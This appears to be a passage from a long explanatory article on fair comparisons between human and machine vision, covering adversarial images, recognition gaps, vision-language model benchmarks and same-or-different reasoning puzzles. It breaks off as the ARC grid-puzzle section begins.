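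Two machines with the same design can fail on largely different images because they were trained on different images. Geirhos and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted photographs from the work on shape and texture. On pictures reduced to their edges, κ between the two copies was only 0.10. It was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet. Training images had much less effect on silhouettes, where the same two comparisons gave values of 0.67 and 0.71. A low κ between a person and a machine could also come from a difference in what they learned from.

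The experiments with children complicate this explanation. An adult of 28 has seen about eight times as many images as a five-year-old, but Huber and colleagues found that people of different ages failed on many of the same distorted images. The average κ between age groups was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks. So a similar amount of experience can't be what makes people's errors alike. They may be alike because people have similar visual systems, or because children and adults see much the same kinds of things. Training networks on video from cameras worn by young children could help separate these explanations. If the networks' errors became more like the children's, the kind of experience would be at least part of the reason.

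## Giving people and machines comparable test conditions

Differences in test conditions could give a person and a machine different scores even if both had learned from the same images. In the 2018 distortion study, people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, while the networks received the complete image file. People also see sharply only at the centre of their vision, whereas a network receives every pixel equally clearly. Some tests restrict the machine to a list of labels but let people answer freely. Others give people instructions that the machine doesn't receive.

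Firestone compares the problem with one that psychologists face when they study babies and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies objects resting on a surface and objects floating in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned grammar.

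Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. An experiment supports each.

### Limiting the machine like a person

An adversarial image is designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In one well-known example, changes to a photograph's pixels that people don't notice switch a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary monitor to display, so people never see what fooled the network. Some researchers nonetheless took adversarial images as proof that networks process images in an alien way.

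In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several CNNs and searched for image changes that still fooled the networks. To make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, a program had to add features that also look dog-like to people. People who saw the altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds became more likely to answer "dog". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the effect was small. People's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. The limits of the eye therefore explain some of the difference between people and networks, but probably not most. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle changes of this kind affect people.

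### Limiting people like the machine

Other adversarial images are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. AlexNet has to pick one of its 1,000 labels, so it can't describe a pattern as "grey bars above a black-and-white swirl" and instead picks "crossword puzzle". The researchers who made these patterns called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but had not tested them on people.

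Zhou and Firestone (2019) restricted people in a similar way in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of the experiments, people had to guess which label a machine had given an image. The average agreement in the table comes from Dujmović and colleagues' reanalysis, and the last column comes from the original paper.

| Images | Choices | Average agreement with the network | Agreement by guessing | People who agreed more often than chance |
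|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| The same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| The same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
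| Photographs with one altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

People did about as well when asked to label the patterns as when asked to guess the machine's answer, so the instruction to guess does not explain the agreement between people and the machine. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the patterns share features with the objects the network names. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a network with a fixed list of labels cannot make that distinction.

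Dujmović and colleagues object that the last column makes weak agreement look strong. Suppose a blindfolded person chooses at random from 48 labels for each of 48 patterns. The chance of matching the network on exactly *k* patterns is

P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)^*k* × (47/48)^(48 − *k*)

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patterns out of 48. This gives 36% for no matches and 37% for one, which leaves 26% for two or more. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of blindfolded people would count. The real figures of 88% and 90% are far higher, but they don't show how much each person agreed. On average, people matched the network on about five of the 48 patterns, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of them.

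A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applied a stricter rule, counting only people whose agreement was statistically distinguishable from guessing. In the first experiment, this lowered the share of people counted from 98% to 81%. But at most 2.5% of people who guessed would pass the stricter test, compared with about half under the original rule, so 81% is still very strong evidence of some agreement.

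Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to test how agreement changes with the alternative labels people are offered. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". That label is easy to choose when the alternatives are random, so the researchers also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit an orange curve. Across ten patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random but only 28.5% when they were close alternatives. Guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its answers even though all the close alternatives were among its 1,000 labels.

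The choice of images also affected how often people agreed with the network. The network was equally confident about several patterns for each category, so 100 people picked the most and least convincing ones. Another group agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing patterns and below chance on the least convincing. The researchers then made new static-like images to fool AlexNet and another CNN, ResNet-18. People's agreement with the networks on these images was no better than chance overall, and it was not significantly above chance for any single image.

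In a published review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, Firestone argues that the original study only set out to show that the patterns were not "totally unrecognizable", and that the new analysis confirms this. By analogy, a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight is not completely ineffective, even if the average loss is small. Firestone also points out that the researchers who picked the labels are human, so it is no surprise that other people found those labels plausible. The test with 48 labels was meant to be extremely demanding, and many people answered too quickly to have read them all. But Firestone accepts that agreement on the new static images was at chance, and suspects the limits of human eyesight are the reason.

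Both sides are largely right because they are answering different questions. The restricted labels partly explain why the network's answers seem so strange, and people can often see some basis for those answers. But the network distinguishes its "volcano" from a lighter and people mostly can't, so it must be using something they don't see or don't use.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Pairs of networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while people choosing among close alternatives picked that label slightly less often than chance. All ten networks had learned ImageNet's categories, so this shared training may explain why they agreed with each other and not with people. The *eLife* reviewers suggested comparing copies of one network trained on separate sets of images, which would have helped test this,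 but none of the five published experiments does so.

### Fitting the task to each

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution, step by step, until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition collapsed suddenly. Most people might recognise an aeroplane from a patch that showed the cockpit and a wheel, for example, but not from a slightly smaller patch. The researchers measured this drop as a "recognition gap":

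recognition gap = share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable patch − share who recognise the largest unrecognisable patch

If 90% of people recognise one patch and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lack.

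But people's answers had determined which patches to use, so Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33, a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, which they also tested on closed outlines. At each step, their program kept the smaller or blurrier version that BagNet-33 recognised best. It stopped when the network gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5 for every further version. On the resulting patches, BagNet-33 had a recognition gap of 0.99.

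This refutes the idea that only people show such a sudden drop, but it does not mean that the network's drop is sharper. The human figure is a share of people, who differ from one another. The machine's figure comes from the probabilities that a single network assigns, which can fall from almost 1 to almost 0, as when the figure for a picture of glasses fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. The 2016 study also did not include BagNet-33, so both the program and the patches changed. People and machines still needed different patches, so they must rely on different details. Firestone considers this less important than a difference in how recognition works, and compares it to a child's preference for stickers over money.

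Funke and colleagues' study of closed outlines gave people and the CNN slightly different tasks. People picked the closed outline from two pictures, which is easier than judging one picture at a time, as the CNN did. By a standard formula in psychology, people who get 88% of pairs right would get only about 80% of single pictures right. The CNN got 99.95% right, so its lead was probably even larger than the scores suggested. Yet people got 90.5% right when the lines were white instead of black, the kind of change that had made the CNN fail. The researchers tested the CNN on 15 variations of the images, but for most of them they expected people to do well without testing them.

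BagNet-33 apparently relied on loose ends to solve the task. When the researchers hid these by surrounding the outline with other short lines, BagNet-33 failed but the original CNN did not. The CNN must therefore have had another method, so finding one possible shortcut does not show that every network uses it.

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks:

1. Isolate the property in question. BagNet-33 is a ResNet-50 with a much smaller field of view, which makes it useful for testing how far small details suffice.
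2. Align the conditions, including practice, viewing time and the choice of images, and report any differences that remain.
3. Distinguish what is necessary from what is sufficient. People may follow a whole outline to see whether it is closed, but a network can score well without doing so.
4. Test whether the result holds for other images and tasks.
5. Resist human bias. It is tempting to assume that a machine with a human-like score solved the problem in a human-like way, or that patches chosen by people suit everyone.

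### Where a vision-language model goes wrong

A VLM can misread a picture, report what it expects to see, or draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. It can also lose marks because of how it has to answer. Researchers can change one part of the test at a time to find out which of these happened.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning. Their benchmark has 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and some with everyday objects. For 209 of the everyday puzzles, a model had to describe the pictures as if to someone who could not see them, and then solve the puzzle. Another model, which agreed with human judges 93% of the time, compared each description with one that people had checked. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published percentages.

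| Model | Correct descriptions | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after an incorrect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% (43 of 184) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% (2 of 16) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% (28 of 32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% (27 of 30) |

The three older models were clearly more likely to fail a puzzle when they had misread the picture. The best models still got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after a correct description, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues take to mean that describing a picture accurately isn't enough. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did just as well after an incorrect description. They may have worked out the answer before writing the description, or left out details they had noticed. For these two models, the method doesn't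 show whether a failure began with misreading the picture or with faulty reasoning.

Giving the model a correct description is a more direct test. Descriptions checked by people, which contained neither the rule nor the answer, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on sequence puzzles from 38.3% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which already described the pictures well, gained only 2 to 6 points. Qwen must often have missed information in the picture, though some of its gain may have come from receiving that information as text rather than as an image.

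Tools made an even bigger difference. OpenAI's o3 solved 40.2% of the rotation puzzles with everyday objects on its own, and 91.8% when it could run code to crop, enlarge and rotate the images. On 3D puzzles with everyday objects, it went from 48.6% to 96.4%, nearly the same as people's 96.7%. The higher scores show what the model and its tools can do together, but code that rotates an image does part of the task that a rotation puzzle is supposed to test.

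Expectation can override a clear picture. In an example from Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and the question is what he wrote. Most of the leading models that they tried answered 114, the correct result of the sum. The benchmark has 4,500 questions about scenes that are unusual but possible. Each model first answers without the image, which reveals what it expects. The researchers drop the questions it happens to get right and then calculate

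prior adherence rate = questions on which the model keeps its wrong answer after seeing the image / all remaining questions

The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 72% for small open models. In Ma and colleagues' results, the rate mostly falls with size within each family of models, in one family from 52% for the smallest model to 30% for the largest. Their claim that larger models are no better fits only some categories of question.

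Such expectations come from training. Wrong answers to easy sums rarely appear in text, so a model trained to predict text learns to predict the right ones. To test whether different training would help, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about unusual but real situations, without any pictures, and its rate fell from 42.7% to 35.1%. Without the images, the model gave the unusual answers only 154 times in 4,500, compared with 147 before, so it had not simply memorised them. Training on text alone had made it rely more on the pictures. By contrast, asking the original model to reason step by step raised the rate to 47.7%.

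The fine-tuning gave the model no practice with images, so it must already have been able to detect at least some of what it had been misreporting. But people also overlook misprints, because they read what they expect. The main results include no human scores, so we can't tell how much more often the models make this kind of mistake than people do.

In *CREATE*, Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested whether models could find a hidden connection between three photographs. One puzzle shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, which are all names of cocktails. People solved 22.8% of 80 such puzzles on average. With a brief prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5%, and none of the other ten models solved more than 12.5%. When the models received the three words instead of the photographs, every model improved by at least 30 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90%.

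Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can find the connections but struggle to get from a picture to the right word. Part of the problem is choosing among several correct words. A model may reasonably label a photograph of a screwdriver "tool", whereas the written word "screwdriver" rules that out. This uncertainty may also explain why the models did worse with photographs even when they named all three intended words. They found the connection in only 26% of 146 such attempts, compared with 53% when given the same words as text.

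People never got the text version, so we don't know whether they would have improved as much. Another language model also proposed the words and their connections, which may have made the text version easier for models than for people. The experiment shows where the models lose points, but not that this weakness is specific to machines.

The wording of the instructions also greatly affected some models' scores, though less than replacing the pictures with words did. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.5% of the puzzles with the brief prompt, well below the human average, but 28.8%, above the average, when the prompt told it to name the word for each image first. A prompt that explained the need to look for second meanings raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 32.5% to 52.5%. Anyone who used only the brief prompt would have underestimated both models.

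The rules for answering also differed. People had up to three attempts and could give up, which they did on 37.5% of the puzzles. The models always gave an answer, and 22.8% of their wrong answers just described what the photographs showed, compared with 8.9% of people's wrong guesses. This may partly be because people who could think of nothing better than a description could give up instead of guessing. Researchers could test this by letting the models give up too, or by requiring people to guess.

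### What a human baseline should report

To interpret a result such as "people scored 22.8%," a reader also needs to know who took part, how many there were, how much practice and time they had, how they were paid, and whether the score is an average or the best person's result.

| | CREATE | VRIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 25 people from university mailing lists | 20 volunteers aged 18 to 55 with mixed academic backgrounds |
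| Puzzles per person | 16 | 30 |
| People per puzzle | 5 | 2 |
| Time | 83.6 seconds per puzzle on average | No limit, with breaks allowed |
| Average score | 16.5% on the first attempt, 22.8% after three | 90.3% on abstract puzzles, 97.7% on everyday ones |

CREATE paid its participants $15 an hour. Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. Zhou and Firestone also addressed effort, by excluding anyone whose typical answer took less than a second.

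People's scores on CREATE also varied widely around the average. Four people solved nothing, five produced about half of all the correct answers, and the best solved 12 of 16 puzzles, or 75%. With so much variation and only 80 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5's 10-point lead over the human average with the brief prompt could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for its 30-point lead with the fuller prompt, but the best person still outscored every model.

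At least one of the five people who tried each puzzle solved it for 70% of the puzzles. This figure describes a group rather than a typical person, so it should be compared with the share of puzzles that at least one of the 11 models solved, which was 49% with the brief prompt. Similarly, a model's score on one attempt should be compared with the human score on one attempt, which was 16.5%.

Practice can change a score during the test. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, people agreed with the network more often in later trials, even though there were only eight. In CREATE, however, people did equally well on the first eight and last eight puzzles. A model that receives each puzzle in a separate conversation cannot improve through practice.

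Firestone also warns against comparing a machine in bad conditions with people imagined at their best, such as a skilled person in good conditions. The VRIQ volunteers had no time limit, so their score of 90.3% shows what careful people can do, and people in a hurry might score much lower.

### When to accept that a difference is real

By Firestone's standard, researchers who claim a deep difference between people and machines should either remove the relevant obstacles or explain why they don't matter. Any difference that remains is more likely to be real. Considering only relevant obstacles matters because someone defending a machine can always think of another one, and if every failure could be due to the test, no result would ever count against the machine.

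An excuse should therefore be specific enough to test. Firestone suggests that people fail on the new static images because of their eyesight. If so, people should start to agree with the networks when such images are made for networks that first pass their input through a model of the retina. If people still did no better than guessing, the excuse would fail. Dujmović and colleagues already have two arguments against it. The same method produced some patterns that people could match to the network's label and others that they couldn't, and networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

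Help for the machine must not do the task for it. A description that leaves out the rule still requires the model to find it. The three written words in CREATE remove a large part of the puzzle, so Claude Opus 5.5's 90% helps identify the source of its errors but is not a fairer score for the original task.

If a clear difference remains after researchers have tested the plausible alternative explanations, they can reasonably accept it for the designs and training they tested. The chimpanzee Nim might have learned grammar with a better method, but after years of careful teaching, the burden of proof was on anyone who thought so. As an example of such a difference in machines, Firestone cites several CNNs that failed to judge whether two shapes were the same, even after a million training examples. That example is now in doubt because Funke and colleagues trained a larger CNN to do the task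 with 28,000 examples.

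## Same-or-different puzzles

The CNNs in Firestone's example failed to judge sameness on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). Other researchers have since repeated the test with larger networks, networks pretrained on far more images, and new kinds of drawings. Their results contradict part of the original claim.

Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. Each of its 23 problems has a hidden rule that separates two groups of pictures. A program draws the pictures as irregular closed outlines in black on white. In problem 1, the two shapes in each picture are identical in one group and different in the other. In problem 20, the rule is that one shape mirrors the other.

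This looked like an unusually fair comparison. There are only two answers, so a long list of labels can't handicap the machine. Nobody has seen the random shapes before, and Fleuret and colleagues chose them partly to reduce the advantage people get from knowing everyday objects. Memorising the shapes doesn't help either, because the program can draw an enormous number of them. Matthew Ricci, who later tested CNNs on the SVRT, explained in Quanta Magazine (2021) why the same-or-different problems are appealing. The answer depends on the relation between the objects, not on what they look like. For example, two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles.

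Twenty students aged 18 to 21 each tried all 23 problems. They saw one picture at a time, chose a group and learned whether they were right, and the earlier pictures stayed on the screen in their correct groups. A student passed by getting seven in a row right, and failed if they hadn't done so after 35 pictures. The students passed in 397 of 460 attempts, or 86%. Nineteen of the 20 passed problem 1, after about 3 pictures on average, and 19 passed problem 20, after about 6. These averages leave out the students who failed and count pictures only up to the start of the run of seven. Someone who guessed every time would have an 11% chance of passing a problem, so the standard was slightly lenient.

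### A cue in the drawings

The pictures contained some unintended cues. Fleuret and colleagues also tested older learning programs, which worked from lists of measurements. With 10,000 training examples of problem 1, the best of these programs got 43% wrong when it used only counts of black pixels in parts of the picture. It got 1.6% wrong when it also used measurements from a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves.

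The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a shape contributes *F*(*k*) to wave *k*. An identical shape at a distance *d* contributes the same amount with a shift, *F*(*k*)e^(−i*k*·*d*). The strength of the wave in the whole picture is then

|*F*(*k*) + *F*(*k*)e^(−i*k*·*d*)| = 2 |*F*(*k*)| |cos(*k*·*d* / 2)|

The cosine falls to zero at regular intervals, so a plot of the wave strengths has evenly spaced dark stripes. Two unrelated shapes don't produce this pattern. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a system that used these wave strengths to solve many of the same-or-different problems after only 20 training pictures. It needed few examples because the transform had already carried out most of the comparison.

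Problem 16 depends on whether pairs of shapes mirror each other across the middle of the picture. The program with Fourier measurements made no errors on it after 1,000 examples, while nine of the 20 students failed it. Those failures are weak evidence that the students lacked the concept of symmetry, and the program's perfect score is equally weak evidence that it had the concept.

### Nine small networks

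Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, gave the SVRT to nine CNNs with two, four or six convolutional layers. They trained each network from scratch on a million pictures per problem, tested it on another million and reported the best of the nine scores. The networks did well on many of the spatial problems, such as judging whether shapes touch, but worse on the same-or-different problems. On some of these, including problems 7 and 20, even the best network was close to chance. In an earlier conference paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) noted that people, by contrast, had needed about six pictures to learn problem 20.

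Different SVRT problems use different pictures, so some problems might be harder for reasons other than the rule. Kim and colleagues therefore made one set of pictures that could be used for both kinds of question. Each picture contained small squares filled with random black and white pixels. One network had to classify the squares as side by side or one above the other, and another had to classify them as identical or different.

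Networks learned the spatial question almost immediately under every condition. Their success on the same-or-different question depended on the size of the area in which the squares could appear. When that area was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never rose above chance, even after 20 million pictures. Enlarging the squares made no visible difference.

This is a clue to what the networks were learning. Enlarging the squares from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7 raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion, so a network that memorised patterns should have done poorly. But widening the area from 30 to 180 pixels raises the number of ways to place one 4-by-4 square relative to another from about 2,800 to about 125,000. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned a separate template for each relative position, which subtracts one part of the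 picture from another and checks whether anything is left. Such a network can give many right answers without a general way to compare two objects.

The difficulty disappeared when Kim and colleagues put each square in a separate picture and ran each picture through its own copy of the same network. They concluded that people probably rely on attention, working memory and grouping parts into objects, which may require feedback connections.

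### Why the failure looked real

Firestone accepted the result as a real difference between people and CNNs because none of the usual unequal conditions seemed to explain it. People did better even though their limited eyesight could only have held them back. People and CNNs chose between the same two answers. Nobody had tailored the pictures to people, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone wrote that few superficial explanations were left, and compared the CNNs with Nim, the chimpanzee who never learned grammar.

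Firestone somewhat overstated the result by describing all the networks as at or near chance on same-or-different judgements, since this was true only of some problems. The argument also covers conditions during the test but not the lifetime of visual practice that people bring to it. Unfamiliar shapes stop people from relying on their knowledge of particular objects, but people still benefit from that practice. The networks, by contrast, started with random settings, so the million pictures were the first they had processed.

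Kim and colleagues' own results also gave reason for caution, because deeper networks did much better than shallower ones on the SVRT's same-or-different problems, whereas depth hardly mattered for the spatial ones. They tested networks with no more than six layers, so their results can't show how a 50-layer network would do.

### A larger network with some experience

Funke and colleagues took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it on each SVRT problem separately. With 28,000 pictures per problem, it scored above 90% on all 23, which refuted the claim that CNNs cannot learn to judge sameness in these pictures. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so the task doesn't require them, though people may still use feedback.

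Both earlier training and depth seem to have helped. When Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch instead of pretraining it on ImageNet, its accuracy fell only slightly on nearly all the spatial problems but more on the same-or-different ones. ImageNet's labels don't indicate whether two things match, so even training that wasn't about sameness was useful. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNet-family networks exceed 99% on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

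Funke and colleagues' results did not rule out the weaker claim that CNNs learn sameness inefficiently. In a footnote, Firestone described an early version of their work as an inefficient, brute-force solution. The 28,000 pictures are far fewer than a million, but thousands of times as many as the students needed. With only 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 did worse on the same-or-different problems than on the spatial ones. Funke and colleagues reply that a human visual system trained from scratch might show the same pattern. Nobody can run that experiment, but their objection means that the number of examples a learner needs can't by itself show whether it learns less well or just has less experience.

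### Carrying the rule to other drawings

ResNet-50 may also have succeeded without learning what "same" means. One program drew both the training and test pictures, so the network could have relied on some regularity in that program's drawings. Someone who understands "same" can apply it to shapes as different as triangles, arrows and teapots.

To test this, Puebla and Bowers (2022) wrote programs to generate nine other kinds of drawing for *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* They took versions of ResNet-50 already trained on either ImageNet photographs or human sketches, trained them on 28,000 pictures from problem 1, and tested them on all ten kinds.

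Their score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen "same" picture higher for sameness than a randomly chosen "different" one. Suppose two "same" pictures get 0.9 and 0.6, and two "different" pictures get 0.7 and 0.2. The "same" picture has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure is lenient because it ignores the cutoff the network uses to choose between the two answers, and that cutoff may be wrong for a new style.

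ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new pictures from the original program and above 0.8 on outlines of polygons, which look much like the originals. Thickening the lines from one pixel to two lowered its score to between 0.7 and 0.8. It scored 0.7 or less on arrows, bent lines, and coloured or filled-in shapes. It made little difference whether the earlier training had used photographs or sketches.

Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on all ten kinds of drawing and tested them on four more. The scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and lower on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The same networks were almost perfect on a spatial question about these pictures, so they could locate the shapes. Putting the two shapes in separate pictures, as Kim and colleagues had done, helped with some kinds of drawing but not all. Puebla and Bowers concluded that current CNNs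 cannot learn the same-different relation.

Some of these tests also made the "different" shapes more alike. In problem 1 they are two unrelated squiggles. The "different" bent lines are mirror images, the connected circles have the same two circles in the opposite order, and two "different" rectangles may differ by only four pixels in width. A network that had learned to answer "same" whenever two shapes are roughly alike would do well on the squiggles and badly on these. That would fit the results on most of the four new kinds of drawing, where the networks' errors were mainly calling different shapes the same. Judging sameness too loosely would also be a more limited failure than having no general concept of it. It can't explain why the networks did poorly on filled and coloured polygons, though, because those differed from each other as much as the originals did.

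All the experiments were simulations, so there is no human baseline for the new drawings. Most adults would presumably do very well on the arrows, but they might miss a four-pixel difference between rectangles shown only briefly.

According to Nautilus, researchers disagreed about these results. Firestone and Puebla thought that CNNs lacked a basic ability that more data or cleverer training could not supply. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept, but warned against concluding that CNNs in general can't learn it.

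### What earlier training adds

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied the earlier training of a CNN (ResNet-50) and a ViT, starting each from scratch, from ImageNet training or from CLIP's training. They then trained each network on 6,400 pictures of one kind: squiggles like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. The test pictures always showed objects that the network had not seen in this training.

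On squiggles, the CNN and the ViT both stayed at chance (50%) when trained from scratch. When they were pretrained with CLIP, the CNN got 97.7% right and the ViT 99.6%. The table shows how well the CLIP-pretrained networks applied the rule to other kinds of picture. Each score is the median of five training runs.

| Trained on | ViT on squiggles | ViT on characters | ViT on coloured shapes | ViT on photographs | ViT, average of the three new kinds | CNN, average of the three new kinds |
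|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 83.9% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 72.6% | 67.6% |

The ViT trained on squiggles did almost perfectly on everything else, but the ViT trained on photographs was at chance on squiggles. With photographs and coloured shapes, a network can compare colours or textures and ignore shape. When Tartaglini and colleagues showed the ViT trained on coloured shapes two objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes, it called them the same 89% of the time. The ViT trained on plain grey shapes did so 2% of the time. Synthetic training pictures worked better than realistic ones here because the network could compare only their shapes.

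Identical pictures of an object match pixel by pixel, so a network might compare small patches rather than objects. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the networks on 1,024 computer-made scenes with two objects on a table, each turned to a random angle so that no two objects matched pixel by pixel. The CLIP-trained ViTs still got 80% to 90% right without training on such scenes, while the other networks, including the CLIP-trained CNN, did not do so consistently.

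These results contradict the view that more data can't help a CNN. Trained from scratch, the CNN could not even learn the rule for squiggles, but starting from CLIP's training, it averaged 84% to 89% on unfamiliar kinds of picture after further training on squiggles or characters. The results also weaken the broader claim about generalisation, because at least one design can learn a general rule from a few thousand synthetic pictures if it has been pretrained on enough data, although networks trained from scratch fail to do so.

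It is less clear that the ViT's design is better. The ViT generalised the rule better than the CNN after training on squiggles or photographs, but the CNN did better after training on characters or coloured shapes. The outcome also depended on chance. One of the five ViTs trained on squiggles did much worse than the rest, as did two of the five CNNs trained on characters.

We also don't know which part of CLIP's training helped. CLIP was trained on many more images than ImageNet contains, and more varied ones, with captions that may include phrases such as "two of" or "same". Much of the learning happened before any training on the puzzles. When Tartaglini and colleagues left the CLIP-trained ViT unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the classifier got between 80% and 100% right on new objects of the kind used in training.

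### Experience before the first puzzle

The next table puts the learners' earlier experience beside the number of examples they received. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the problems differ.

| Learner | Experience before the puzzles | Examples of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Fleuret and colleagues) | 18 to 21 years of seeing | About 6, on average | 19 of 20 learned problem 20 |
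| Small CNNs (Kim and colleagues) | None | 1 million | Near chance on problem 20 |
| ResNet-50 (Funke and colleagues) | About 1.3 million photographs | 28,000 per problem | Above 90% on all 23 problems |
| ResNet-50 and ViT (Tartaglini and colleagues) | None | 6,400 | Chance on squiggles |
| ViT with CLIP's training (Tartaglini and colleagues) | 400 million captioned images | 6,400 | 99.6% on squiggles, 97.8% on other kinds |

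Among the networks, earlier experience predicts success better than the number of examples does. The original comparison was between the most experienced learners and the least experienced ones.

But experience probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Tartaglini and colleagues cite research in which infants under a year old generalised the relation after fewer than ten examples, and Ricci and colleagues cite newly hatched ducklings that learned it from a single example. A duckling has hardly seen anything, so its brain must be built in a way that makes sameness easy to learn. This is better evidence of a real difference than the students' scores, but only of a difference in how quickly a learner picks up the relation, not in whether it can learn it at all. Ducklings and infants also did simpler tasks than the SVRT, and Fleuret and colleagues doubted whether young children would match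 the students on it.

A fairer test of learning speed would give a network practice in learning rules before counting how many examples it needs for a new one. Meta-learning provides this practice by training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one, which is closer to the experience of a student who has already solved many puzzles. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) uses this approach and concludes that CNNs can learn the relation.

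We can't tell from Tartaglini and colleagues' pictures whether the best networks can distinguish shapes that differ only slightly, like those in Puebla and Bowers' hardest drawings. An experimenter could take a ViT already trained with CLIP, train it further on squiggles, and test both it and people on mirrored lines and swapped circles. If the network called mirrored lines the same and people did not, the experimenter could add some near-identical squiggles to its training and see whether the error disappeared on the other drawings too.

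A researcher can match the number of examples directly by showing a VLM six labelled pictures in a prompt, just as a student sees six on a screen. The SVRT's pictures and rules have been public since 2011 and may be in a VLM's training data, so this test would need a new drawing program and rules that are not among the original 23.

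## ARC grid puzzles and games

The SVRT has only 23 rules, so a machine can practise every one of them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, has a different rule for each puzzle. Its current name is ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Machines usually receive the colours as numbers. In this invented puzzle, 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

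```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
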